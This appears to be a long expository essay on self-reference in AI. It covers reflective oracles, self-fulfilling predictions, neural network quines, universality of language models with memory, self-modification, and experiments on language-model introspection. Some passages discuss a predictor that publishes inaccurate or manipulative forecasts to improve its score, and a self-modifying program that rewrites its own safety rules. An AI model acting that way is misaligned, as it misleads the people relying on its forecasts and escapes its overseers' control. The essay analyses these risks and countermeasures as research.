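No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a contrary machine could calculate *q*, the oracle's probability of answering yes when asked whether the machine will output 1, instead of asking the oracle. The machine could then output 0 if *q* is greater than 1/2 and 1 otherwise. This calculation involves no chance, so the machine would always give the same output, and the oracle would have to predict it with certainty. But the machine would do the opposite of what the oracle predicted, so no value of *q* would be consistent. Estimating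 *q* by asking the oracle many times doesn't cause this contradiction, because the estimate varies at random.

However, Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach its answers. At stage *k*, the program assigns provisional probabilities to the first *k* questions, in steps of 1/2^*k*. It runs the machines those questions are about for *k* steps and checks whether the probabilities violate the oracle's conditions. If they do, it tries other probabilities for that stage, and if none work, it revises its choices at earlier stages. Each stage has only finitely many possibilities, so the choice at any given stage eventually stops changing.

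An agent can use the latest guess at any time, but it can't tell how close that guess is. Wyeth and Hutter still see limit computability as an advantage of agents with reflective oracles, because it is a stronger computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI. They consider the lack of a bound on these agents' computing time a serious limitation.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling predictions

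A reaction to a prediction can have several fixed points. Suppose two agents meet on a narrow road and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. They can both keep left, both keep right, or each choose a side at random with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which side the agents take. Agents that consult the same oracle play the same equilibrium, but agents with different oracles could end up on opposite sides. Meulemans and colleagues also don't know whether their inductor is unique, even after they fix its initial probabilities.

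The choice matters more when the predictor affects people. Suppose depositors react to a published probability *p* that their bank will fail, and the resulting chance of failure is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The forecasts 0, 1/2 and 1 are all correct once published. The bank survives if the forecast is 0 and fails if it is 1. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, so accuracy alone gives no reason to choose the one that saves the bank. If the predictor instead repeatedly replaces its forecast with the resulting chance of failure, the starting forecast decides the outcome. Starting at 0.4 gives 0.352 and then moves towards 0, while starting at 0.6 gives 0.648 and then moves towards 1.

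Abram Demski explored the problem in a 2019 story about a company whose machine, the Predict-O-Matic, makes predictions on almost any subject. The company's staff argue about whether the machine will manipulate the world through self-fulfilling predictions. One view is that a machine that optimizes for accuracy will choose predictions that make people easier to predict. Another is that training only corrects the machine's errors, so the machine may settle on a self-fulfilling prediction without searching for one.

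Whether a predictor's forecasts stay correct after they are published depends on how it learns. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study predictors that are scored for accuracy and can influence the outcome. The scores they consider reward honest probabilities when the predictor has no such influence. When it does, an inaccurate forecast may get the best score. Suppose an event has probability 0.1 + 0.5*p* after the predictor publishes *p*, and the penalty is the squared difference between *p* and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The only correct forecast is 0.2, with an average penalty of 0.16. A forecast of 0 is wrong, since the event then has probability 0.1, but its average penalty is only 0.10 because it makes the event less likely and so easier to predict.

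A stop-gradient is a training rule that treats the outcome as given and ignores the forecast's effect on it. In this example, if the forecast starts at 0, the event has probability 0.1, so the predictor moves its forecast towards 0.1. When the forecast is 0.1, the probability is 0.15, and the corrections continue until the forecast reaches 0.2. The rule removes the incentive to publish a false forecast, but in the bank example it could still lead to either survival or failure.

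A designer can instead prevent the prediction from influencing its own score. In Stuart Armstrong's proposed "counterfactual oracle", a mechanism sometimes erases the answer before anyone reads it. The oracle receives a score only when its answer is erased, so it has no incentive to choose an answer for its effects on readers. In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues discussed a similar approach for language models used as predictors, in which the user asks what would happen if nobody saw the model's prediction.

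This avoids the choice among fixed points by answering a different question. In the election example, the question is what share of the vote the candidate would get without a published forecast, and the correct answer is 0.7. If someone published 0.7 as a forecast of the real election, she would get 0.42.

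## Neural networks and their own weights

A quine can print its own text because a program can produce output of any length, one character after another. A feed-forward neural network, in which numbers pass through the layers once from input to output, produces a fixed number of outputs. It almost always has more weights than outputs, so it cannot output all its weights at once.

### Why weights outnumber outputs

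Suppose a network has three inputs, four units in a middle layer and two output units, and each unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Each connection has its own weight, so the network has 3 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 20 weights but only two outputs. Each extra output unit adds four more weights, so the weights would still outnumber the outputs. With 20 output units, the network would have 12 + 80 = 92 weights.

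If the last layer of a network receives *a* numbers and produces *b* outputs, it has *a* × *b* weights, which is more than *b* unless *a* is 1. If *a* is 1, the last layer has *b* weights, and any earlier layer adds at least one more. A network therefore has more weights than outputs unless it has a single input and no earlier layer, in which case each output is the input multiplied by one weight. If the input is 1, this network outputs all its weights exactly, but it can only multiply its input by fixed numbers.

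This count doesn't strictly apply to networks that reuse the same weight for many connections, but in practice they can have the same problem. Chang and Lipson's *Neural Network Quine* (2018) gives the example of two well-known image generators that use 12 million and 1 million parameters to produce pictures of only 784 pixels.

### Asking for one weight at a time

Chang and Lipson's solution is to have the network output one weight at a time. The input is a coordinate that identifies a weight, and the output is the network's estimate of that weight. Software outside the network goes through the coordinates and collects the estimates.

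Chang and Lipson represent each coordinate as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the weight. Their network has 20,100 weights, so the list has 20,100 entries. A single number such as 500 wouldn't work as the coordinate, because the network would give nearly the same answer for 500 and 501, although neighbouring weights can be very different.

Connecting the list's 20,100 entries to a layer of 100 units takes about two million multipliers. If the network had to output these multipliers too, the list would need two million more entries, which would require still more multipliers. Chang and Lipson therefore choose the multipliers at random, keep them fixed and leave them out of the weights that the network has to reproduce. To rebuild the whole network, one would need both a perfect set of answers and these fixed multipliers, or the random-number generator and starting value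 that produced them.

Training such a network is awkward because every adjustment to the weights also changes the correct answers. Chang and Lipson measure the error by adding up the squared differences between each weight and the network's answer for it. After 100 rounds of ordinary training, the total fell from 90.16 (a typical error of about 0.067 per weight) to 32.10 (about 0.040). They also alternated ordinary training with a method they call regeneration, which replaces the network's weights with its own answers. This reduced the total to 0.86 (about 0.0065).

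A small error can be misleading, though, because shrinking all the weights also shrinks the error. If every weight is zero, the network outputs zero for every input, which makes it a perfect but useless quine. Regeneration without ordinary training quickly led to this solution. When regeneration alternated with training, the weights stayed about as large as in a normal network, so the result was not trivial. The network still reproduced its weights only approximately, whereas the 41-character Python quine prints its text exactly.

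Chang and Lipson also trained a slightly larger network to recognise handwritten digits while reproducing its weights. It classified 90.41 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 96.33 per cent for an identical network trained only to recognise digits. After the first few rounds, training improved classification at the expense of self-replication, and if it continued, the error in the copied weights grew enormously.

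### Copying weights and copying code

Later networks copied their weights much more accurately using a different kind of input. Illium, Zorn and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators*, describe a method by Thomas Gabor and colleagues in which the network receives a weight's position and current value and must output that value. Because computer arithmetic is imprecise, they count a network as a self-replicator if every output is within a small distance ε of the correct weight. Gabor and colleagues trained networks for which ε was at most a ten-millionth.

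This task is easier than Chang and Lipson's because the input contains the answer. A network that passes on the value it receives can copy its own weights or those of any other network, much like von Neumann's copier. Its output is grounded, because if someone changes a weight, the software feeds in the new value and the copy changes too, but the network depends on the software to read the weights. Chang and Lipson's network produces the value without being given it, but if someone changes a weight after training, the network's answer for that weight may not change to match.

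Illium and colleagues built larger networks in which a small self-replicating network takes the place of each weight. When the larger network had to add two numbers, the small networks could learn both to replicate themselves and to contribute to the sum. When it had to classify images, some small networks specialised in replication and others in classification. The experiments suggest that removing the small networks that specialise in replication reduces the larger network's accuracy only slightly.

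Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, objects that a neural network quine is hardly a true self-replicator, since it produces neither the machinery that trains it nor the machinery that copies it. His own network reproduces the text of the program that trains it instead of its weights. It works as follows:

1. The program reads its own text and stores a copy in memory.
2. It trains a network to generate this text one character at a time. The network receives its previous output as input, along with some random numbers, but not the stored text.
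3. When the network generates the text correctly, the program writes it to a new file and runs it.
4. The new program starts again with a new, untrained network.

A short program can create and train a network with many weights, which removes the counting problem. But the program's text doesn't specify the trained weights, and each new network will probably end up with different ones. The program also needs a computer that can run it, although Schmidgall claims that it depends on nothing but itself during replication. It gets its text by reading it, so the network learns from a description supplied from outside.

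In all these experiments, the network produces one number or character at a time, and the complete copy exists only in a list or file outside the network. A language model can also produce a long text piece by piece, and if it can read what it has written, it can do much more than copy.

### A language model with an external memory

A language model with fixed parameters can read only a limited amount of text at once. If it always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), it is a finite machine, with at most one state for each text that fits in its context. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that an unlimited external memory removes this restriction. Schuurmans used Google's Flan-U-PaLM without changing any of its 540 billion parameters.

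The memory is a table of names and values. Simple software fetches an instruction from it, fills in any values the instruction refers to and gives the resulting text to the model. It then searches the model's output for assignments such as "set location 42 to 1", stores these in memory and fetches the next instruction. The model therefore acts as the processor of an ordinary computer.

With this arrangement, Schuurmans simulated a small universal Turing machine with 15 internal states and two symbols. Each numbered memory location holds one square of the tape, and another location holds the position of the head. Each state has a prompt that gives its rule. If the machine is in state A and the current square holds a 0, for example, the model must output instructions to leave the 0, move right and switch to state B.

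There are only 29 cases, because in one of the 15 states the rule is the same for both symbols. Schuurmans tested them all, and the model gave the correct output every time. This proves that the combined system can carry out any computation, however long, because every step is one of these 29 cases. The proof assumes unlimited memory and a model that always gives the same output for the same input.

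Each prompt contains the possible outputs, and the model only has to pick the right one. Even so, Schuurmans found its behaviour brittle. Some other models failed, and he could not get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else", so he rewrote them without the "otherwise".

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) describes Schuurmans's result as weaker because it needs outside software to interpret the model's output. The 2024 paper avoids this software by using the model's own growing text as the memory. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, applied this approach to a Llama 4 model from Meta. The model repeatedly reads two symbols at the front of a string and adds one or two to the end, after which the reading position moves forward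 one symbol. A system of this kind with 1,857 rules can simulate the same universal Turing machine. The researchers used an automated search to find a single prompt that made the model follow every rule correctly.

They got the same result with untrained networks that had random weights. They kept each network fixed and trained a separate code to translate the system's symbols into inputs the network would handle correctly. So universality requires very little of the network, though finding the code took training on the rules. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training on human text makes language models' ability to compute anything computable easier to use, rather than creating that ability. Their method still relies on an external store because the string can grow far beyond the model's context, so simple software has to keep it and move the reading position.

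### What a program on this system can know

Because the combined system is universal, the recursion theorem applies to the programs it runs. For example, some program for Schuurmans's simulated machine writes its own text on the tape. That text contains none of Flan-U-PaLM's 540 billion parameters, just as the Python quine prints its 41 characters but nothing about the chip it runs on.

The program can't even determine from its simulated steps which model is running it, because any model that handles the 29 cases correctly gives the same results, whatever its parameters are. The recursion theorem therefore doesn't imply that a language model knows its own parameters or can work them out.

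Someone could copy a model's parameter file into its external memory, but the file would be far too large for the model's context window. The Llama 4 model, for example, has about 400 billion parameters and a context window of about a million tokens, so even at one token per parameter, the file would fill the window about 400,000 times.

The model could still read the file in parts. For instance, a program can find the largest parameter by going through the file and remembering only the largest one so far. The file would be a supplied description, like von Neumann's tape, so conclusions about the model would be correct only if the model was running from that file.

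With the file in memory, the combined system could in principle simulate the model, but it would be extremely slow. The Llama 4 model uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so computing one token takes at least that many multiplications. Even if the simulated machine could do a whole multiplication each time it called the model, it would need about 17 billion calls to predict the output of a single call.

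### The introspection threshold conjecture

Zhang and colleagues argue that a system needs to simulate itself from its own description if it is to keep improving itself without outside help. They take the idea of a threshold from von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build equally or more complex ones. Their "introspection threshold conjecture" is that a system can sustain recursive self-modification, in which each version produces the next, only if it starts with a program that does the following:

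1. It obtains its own text and simulates it for a limited number of steps, as Cutland's program does.
2. An evaluator judges the simulated run.
3. A modifier uses this judgment to change the text.
4. The program outputs the changed text, which runs as the next version.

Kleene's theorem guarantees that such programs exist. The paper, however, describes them with an equation like Rogers's, which, read literally, would mean that the modification never changes what the program computes. The mistake is easy to correct, because Kleene's form of the theorem gives a program that outputs the modified text.

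The paper's completeness theorem, that a program of this kind can turn into any other program in a finite number of steps, is false as stated. Under the paper's definitions, a program's stored evaluator and modifier determine its next version, so a program whose modifier always returns the text unchanged will never turn into anything else. The proof uses a modifier that goes through all possible texts and an evaluator that accepts every change, so it shows at most that a program with a suitable modifier can turn into any other, not that the changes are improvements.

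Zhang and colleagues also infer that a program can rewrite any safety rule in its own text, so only something outside the program can enforce such a rule unconditionally. The same objection applies, since some modifiers never change the rule. Enforcing the rule from outside may still be wise, because it may be hard to verify that a given modifier won't change it.

A second theorem is that if a finite program can make every possible edit to itself without receiving its text from outside, it must contain a description of itself and an interpreter for that description. The proof relies on the claim that, to make an edit that changes nothing, the program must output its whole text. This is correct if the program makes each new version by writing it out in full. But a program that can overwrite single locations in its own memory can change one without describing the rest, and it can leave itself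 unchanged without writing anything.

A third theorem, which applies Rice's theorem to self-improvement, is that no general procedure can determine which programs perform well enough. This is correct if performance depends only on what a program computes, and it is why the evaluator checks only a simulation of limited length. The paper also argues that if the evaluator accepts only changes that are proven to be beneficial, the program is equivalent to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving the change is worthwhile.

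None of these theorems shows that sustained improvement requires self-simulation. The second comes closest, but it concerns the ability to make any possible edit, and a system might improve for a long time with a much smaller range. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't guarantee better performance and that it is an open empirical question whether they apply to language models.

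The paper cites findings that language models soon stop improving when they revise their own work as evidence for the threshold. These findings fit the conjecture, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the models are poor judges of their own answers. The paper treats the loss of quality from training on AI-generated text as a separate cause that would affect even a system with a perfect self-model.

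Improvement from one version to the next doesn't always require self-simulation. Each of Schmidgall's programs produced two offspring, with random changes to settings such as network size and learning rate. At most 16 programs could run at once, so faster replicators displaced slower ones. The average time to produce a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41 over the course of 500 programs. The programs had their own text but never simulated themselves. Zhang and colleagues exclude such random changes from their theorem because the program doesn't choose them. Since only a few settings could change, the improvement might soon have levelled off, so the experiment doesn't refute a conjecture about sustained improvement.

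### The case for "quasi-introspection"

Zhang and colleagues describe current language models as having only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge that falls short of their formal definition. They base this on a review of experiments, which found that the models have partial self-models, predict their own behaviour poorly, detect their own errors unreliably and modify themselves only shallowly. They present it as an assessment of current systems, not a consequence of the recursion theorem.

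One proposed reason the models fall short is that nobody has shown that deployed models can read and change their own weights, which are far too large for the context window. The lack of access is an obstacle, but the size is a smaller one because a system can read a long description in parts.

Another reason they give is that weights are numbers rather than symbols, so a network's description of itself can only be approximate and its errors will build up. This is true of networks that have to predict their own weights, like Chang and Lipson's, but a computer can copy the parameter file exactly because it stores each weight as a finite string of bits.

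The paper also notes that a single pass through a network allows only limited computation. It accepts that generating text step by step partly overcomes this limit, but objects that the model is then working with its own text and not with its internal computations. This fairly describes how models normally work, but a universal system that has the parameter file could use text to carry out those computations too, though this would take billions of calls per token.

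Whether a language model lacks the required self-description therefore depends on what counts as the system. The model alone has no readable copy of its parameters. A system that also includes the parameter file and software to run it could start a copy of the model, test it and change the file. Zhang and colleagues would count this as outside help if someone else supplied the file, but their definition of self-containment would allow it if the file was part of the system from the start.

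## What language models can report without outside records

A language model normally can't read its own parameter file, but its parameters shape everything it writes, and each layer of the network works on activations from earlier layers. Information about the model can therefore reach its answers without passing through any text. If asked which company made it, a model may answer with a fact it learned in training. If asked whether its answer to a particular riddle would begin with a vowel, it could solve the riddle without writing out the solution and check the first letter. If asked whether someone has just interfered with its activations, it can answer reliably only if its current activations influence what it says.

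A model can also learn about itself by reading its earlier output. That output is an external store, so researchers have to rule it out as the source of a report before they can attribute the report to anything inside the model.

### What makes a report introspective

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for an introspective report of an internal state:

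1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the state causes the description.
3. Internality: the influence does not pass through text that the model has already produced.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model has registered that it is in the state before it reports it, and does not merely turn the state into words.

A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, since transformers are the standard design, but it would repeat this phrase from its training whatever its internal state. A model that notices from its own previous sentences that it keeps returning to one topic fails the third criterion. Lindsey also imagines researchers who stimulate a model's representation of love and ask what it is thinking about. The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes "love" the most likely next word. This report is accurate,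 grounded and internal, but it fails the fourth criterion because nothing in the model recognised the state before the word appeared. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that any model meets this criterion.

A rival test, for privileged access, compares the model with an outside observer. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues (2025) require a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses as little computation. A model that infers its state from its own transcript can give a grounded report, because the state shaped the transcript, but it has no privileged access if any other reader could draw the same conclusion.

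Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider privileged access necessary but not sufficient for introspection. They also require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. Their counterexample is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very reliable, and no one who saw only the input could match it, but it does not monitor the activations in the sense they mean. They compare second-order computation to reflection in programming, which Smith's 3-Lisp provides by giving a program a description of its own running state.

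A model's report can be reliable without second-order computation, because a simple rule that responds to the right fact is enough. Second-order computation is needed to support the stronger claim that the model observes its own workings.

### Facts learned in training

A model can learn facts about its behaviour without reading a description of it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained language models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines by five attributes, such as noise and price. Each attribute has a random hidden weight, and he prefers the machine with the higher weighted total. The training examples included his choices but not the weights. The researchers then asked the model to state the weights in a fresh context, where it could not look back at its choices.

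A model with 32 billion parameters learned to act on preferences well before it could report them. In the earlier of two saved versions, the weights implied by the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights behind those preferences, where 1 is a perfect match. But the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with those its choices implied. In the later version, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to state weights.

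The location of the preferences in the network seems to explain the delay. When the researchers removed the effects of training layer by layer, the later version responded five or six layers earlier than the first. They suspect that the parts of the network that put knowledge into words can use only information that is available early enough. In support of this, a 40-layer model that could not state its weights accurately after ordinary training did much better when training changed only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

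If a report is grounded in the behaviour it describes, the two should depend on some of the same components. Atkinson and colleagues measured how much each component of a small trained addition to the network contributed to the model's choices and to its reports, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. The method doesn't require knowing whether the reports are true, so it might help where nobody can check them. However, the researchers built all the accurate models on the later version and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so some other difference between the versions may have contributed to this gap.

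Singh and colleagues point out that accurate reports in experiments of this kind may come from stored self-knowledge rather than real-time monitoring. This is a fair description, but stored self-knowledge can still be grounded if the model also uses it to make its choices.

### Working out an answer silently

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of answers they had not given, such as the second character or whether the answer would be an even number. They then checked each prediction by running the model on the prompt separately. They asked about properties because a model could reproduce the answer itself by ignoring the hypothetical and just responding to the prompt. The model also had to make its prediction without writing out any reasoning.

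At first, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model, meaning that they trained it further, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. To test for privileged access, they also trained each model on the same facts about another model:

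| Model being predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training data did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

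In a second test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They trained it on 1,000 answers by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about what it would answer. For example, the original model might continue a list of countries with Somalia and the changed model with China. Asked to predict the second character of its answer, a changed model relying on an old description of itself would still say "o", while one using its current tendencies would say "h". On prompts where the behaviour had changed, the predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. The predictions therefore tended to follow the model's current behaviour, as grounded reports should, but nearly two-thirds of them failed to match it.

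Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their answers. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", the middle layers might arrive at "Fuji", and later layers might then pick out the second letter, "u". This takes much less computation than a machine simulating itself step by step, because the network uses the same layers that would have produced the answer anyway, and the only extra work is extracting the letter.

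The models' failures fit this explanation. They could not beat the guessing baseline when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story or the length of a response. Writing a review takes many runs of the network, while an immediate one-word reply allows only one or a few. The researchers did not look inside the models for evidence of the simulation.

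Other results suggest that this self-knowledge does not come from a special faculty. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) reports that Song and colleagues (2025) asked models about language and found no privileged access to their own linguistic knowledge. In Lindsey's summary of their argument, a model predicts other models better the more they resemble it, and it resembles itself most of all. Song and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond this effect of similarity.

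This objection is compatible with simulation, since a model that works out its own answer has also worked out a near-copy's answer. The advantage then comes from being able to run the right mechanism. Whether to call it privileged access depends on whether a near-copy counts as an outside observer. Lindsey prefers to call the ability self-modelling and keep "introspection" for access to current internal states. Singh and colleagues accept that simulation can give privileged access, but it does not meet their second condition, because a model can compute an answer without representing that it is doing so.

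### Predicting what would change an answer

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built a benchmark of nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour. Models have to predict whether a small change to a prompt would alter their answer, estimate their accuracy, say how often their output will have some feature, and write an edit that would change their answer. The prompts cover mathematics, programming, safety and fairness.

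Raw accuracy can mislead on such questions. If edits change a model's answer in only 5 per cent of cases, the model can be right 95 per cent of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure skill by subtracting the score of a simple predictor that uses the model's overall tendencies but not the particular example. A skill of 0 means the model does no better than this predictor.

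The 18 language models tested had some skill at predicting their own behaviour but made elementary mistakes. In one mathematics problem, a short piece of misleading information changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine out of ten attempts by GPT-5.5 and in all ten by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models had predicted that their answers would not change. In a programming task, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92 per cent chance that its code would use at least one of a list of built-in functions. It based this estimate on how programmers usually solve the problem, but only one of its five solutions used any of the functions.

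Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward predictions that matched the model's measured behaviour, with training questions built from about 100 other datasets. Overall skill rose in all three model families they trained, and training on one kind of question often helped with others. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate correct answers, did not transfer reliably between kinds of question. A harder set of questions about long conversations helped two of the models but made the third, Qwen3-8B, worse.

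The gains did not consistently come from privileged access. A trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B showed an advantage for self-prediction on one task.

This seems to contradict Binder and colleagues, but they also found no such advantage on a similar question. When they asked whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would affect an answer, Llama predicted itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5 per cent. Another model may do well on such questions because many models change their answers under the same kinds of pressure. The next animal or country that a model will name is more specific to that model, so being able to run the mechanism helps more.

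### Injecting a concept

To find out whether models can detect their current activations, Lindsey changed the activations and left the text alone. For the concept "dust", the experiment went as follows:

1. Record the activations of a Claude model as it is about to respond to "Tell me about dust", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the concept.
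2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the list of numbers to the activations at one layer while the model processes the question and answers it.

A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already written an odd word could infer the injection from its own answer. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

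In most trials the model failed. After an injection of "ocean", it reported detecting nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." After "amphitheaters", its answer began with a denial, then included the word, and only then described it as out of place. When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the response, and the model reported seeing a speck of dust.

Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes by trying them with unrelated questions whose answer was no. They did not increase the number of yes answers. The model still succeeded in 18 per cent of trials when the instructions invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which suggests that it was not claiming detections just as an excuse to talk about the concept. Telling the model about the experiment mattered more. When Lindsey only asked whether it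 was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

These controls support the model's claims that something was there and that it concerned dust. The model often also described the thought as intrusive or artificial, but the experiment provides no way to check such details.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word did not have this effect. So the model's answer depended partly on what its earlier activations had represented, which it can still access when processing later text. When the model claimed the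 word as its own, its answer was false because the injection had changed those activations.

### Which components carry the detection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, a model with public parameters, detects injected concepts. They broke the activity of its layers into features, which are patterns that respond to particular things. Some features, called gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Others, called evidence carriers, respond more strongly as an injection gets stronger. Each carrier responds to its own kinds of disturbance, and together they suppress the gates, which weakens the default "No" so that the model can answer "Yes".

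The researchers tested this account by resetting up to 200 gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent, even though the injected concept was still in the activations. When they gave the gates their injected values in a run without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1 per cent of trials. No small group of the hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers was essential.

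The ability to tell whether a thought had been injected appeared during the last stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. Across saved versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to almost zero only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answers did not achieve this.

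Other parts of this training seem to hide the ability. Models learn to refuse certain requests, and perhaps also to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity that produces refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Adding a single trained set of numbers to the activations raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, without any false alarms. A low detection rate in ordinary conversation may therefore be due more to how the model was trained to respond than to a lack of information in its activations.

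### Sensing that something is unusual

Detecting an injected concept and identifying it involve largely separate mechanisms, which peaked at different layers in Macar and colleagues' experiments. At one injection strength, the ordinary Gemma model detected the injection in 10.8 per cent of trials, but both detected it and named the concept in only 4.6 per cent. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), as described by Macar and colleagues, found that models could often tell that something was wrong but made up what it was. One possible reason is that the injection makes the model treat ordinary text as improbable, though this explained only part of the behaviour.

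Singh and colleagues tested whether the models detect injections specifically or anything unusual. In their "gaslight" trials, they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could tell injections from ordinary trials, much as Claude did, but they often labelled the gaslight trials as injections too. When the researchers added a third answer for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no manipulation. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

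The result is evidence against the claim that these models recognise interference with their activations as interference. They may still be sensitive to their internal states, because a prompt about an obsession also produces unusual activations. Singh and colleagues note that a system could monitor the content of a state without identifying its source.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in which models learned from examples in the prompt to report a measurement of their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues chose measurements unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. The models may never have used privileged access in these experiments. Privileged access is needed, however, to detect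 an injection that leaves the text unchanged.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models to locate an injected concept instead of answering yes or no. They injected the concept at one of ten tokens, or at none, and took the answer from the model's first output, so it had no text of its own to learn from. Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, three small models found the right one in 44 to 66 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. A general tendency to say yes can't explain this. Random disturbances of the same size did not produce the same result. However, the test used only the 300 concepts that had worked best. False alarms could also be frequent. With digits in shuffled order as labels, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of trials without an injection.

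The models' reports of location depended largely on two groups of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A group of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported any location, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which location it reported. When Zou and colleagues redirected the later heads to a different token, the models most often named that token. Macar and colleagues had found no single attention head that mattered much. The results may differ because in the experiment by Zou and colleagues, information had to travel from an earlier token to the point where the model answered.

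Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's states. They disagree partly about what "introspection" means, and finding the attention heads that cause a report does not resolve that disagreement.

### Easy traces and ordinary states

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026) narrows the dispute by showing how little a correct report of an injection's location may require. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues injected a disturbance into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one. On the same trials, they trained a simple classifier to find the sentence from the model's activations at the point where the model would answer.

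Before training, when all the model's weights were random, the classifier found the right sentence in 37.2 per cent of trials. Early in training, it was right in 98.3 per cent, while the model's own answers were no better than chance, at 11.1 per cent. By the end of basic training, the model's answers were right in 89.6 per cent of trials. So the disturbance leaves a trace that the network passes along without having learned anything about itself, and the model later learns to use such information in an answer.

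The injection was four times the typical size of the activations, and the researchers chose the layer because the model did best there. With an injection of the same relative strength six layers later, the model's accuracy was only 37.7 per cent. The researchers also did not show that the model relies on the same trace as the classifier. But their result makes it harder to infer a general ability to inspect one's own computation from success at this task. It also qualifies the finding that detection comes from preference training, since this model could report a location without that training. Reporting where a disturbance is, when told that there is one, may be easier than judging whether there is one.

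Another disadvantage of injected concepts is that models never encounter them in normal use. In October 2026, Geiping proposed training models to report states that do occur in normal use and that anyone with access to the computation can check. He compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, in each layer and select a few of them for every token. A researcher might ask such a model which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". With 256 experts, a random guess would be right one time in 256. Other questions concern the model's second or third choice for the next token, or how uncertain it was.

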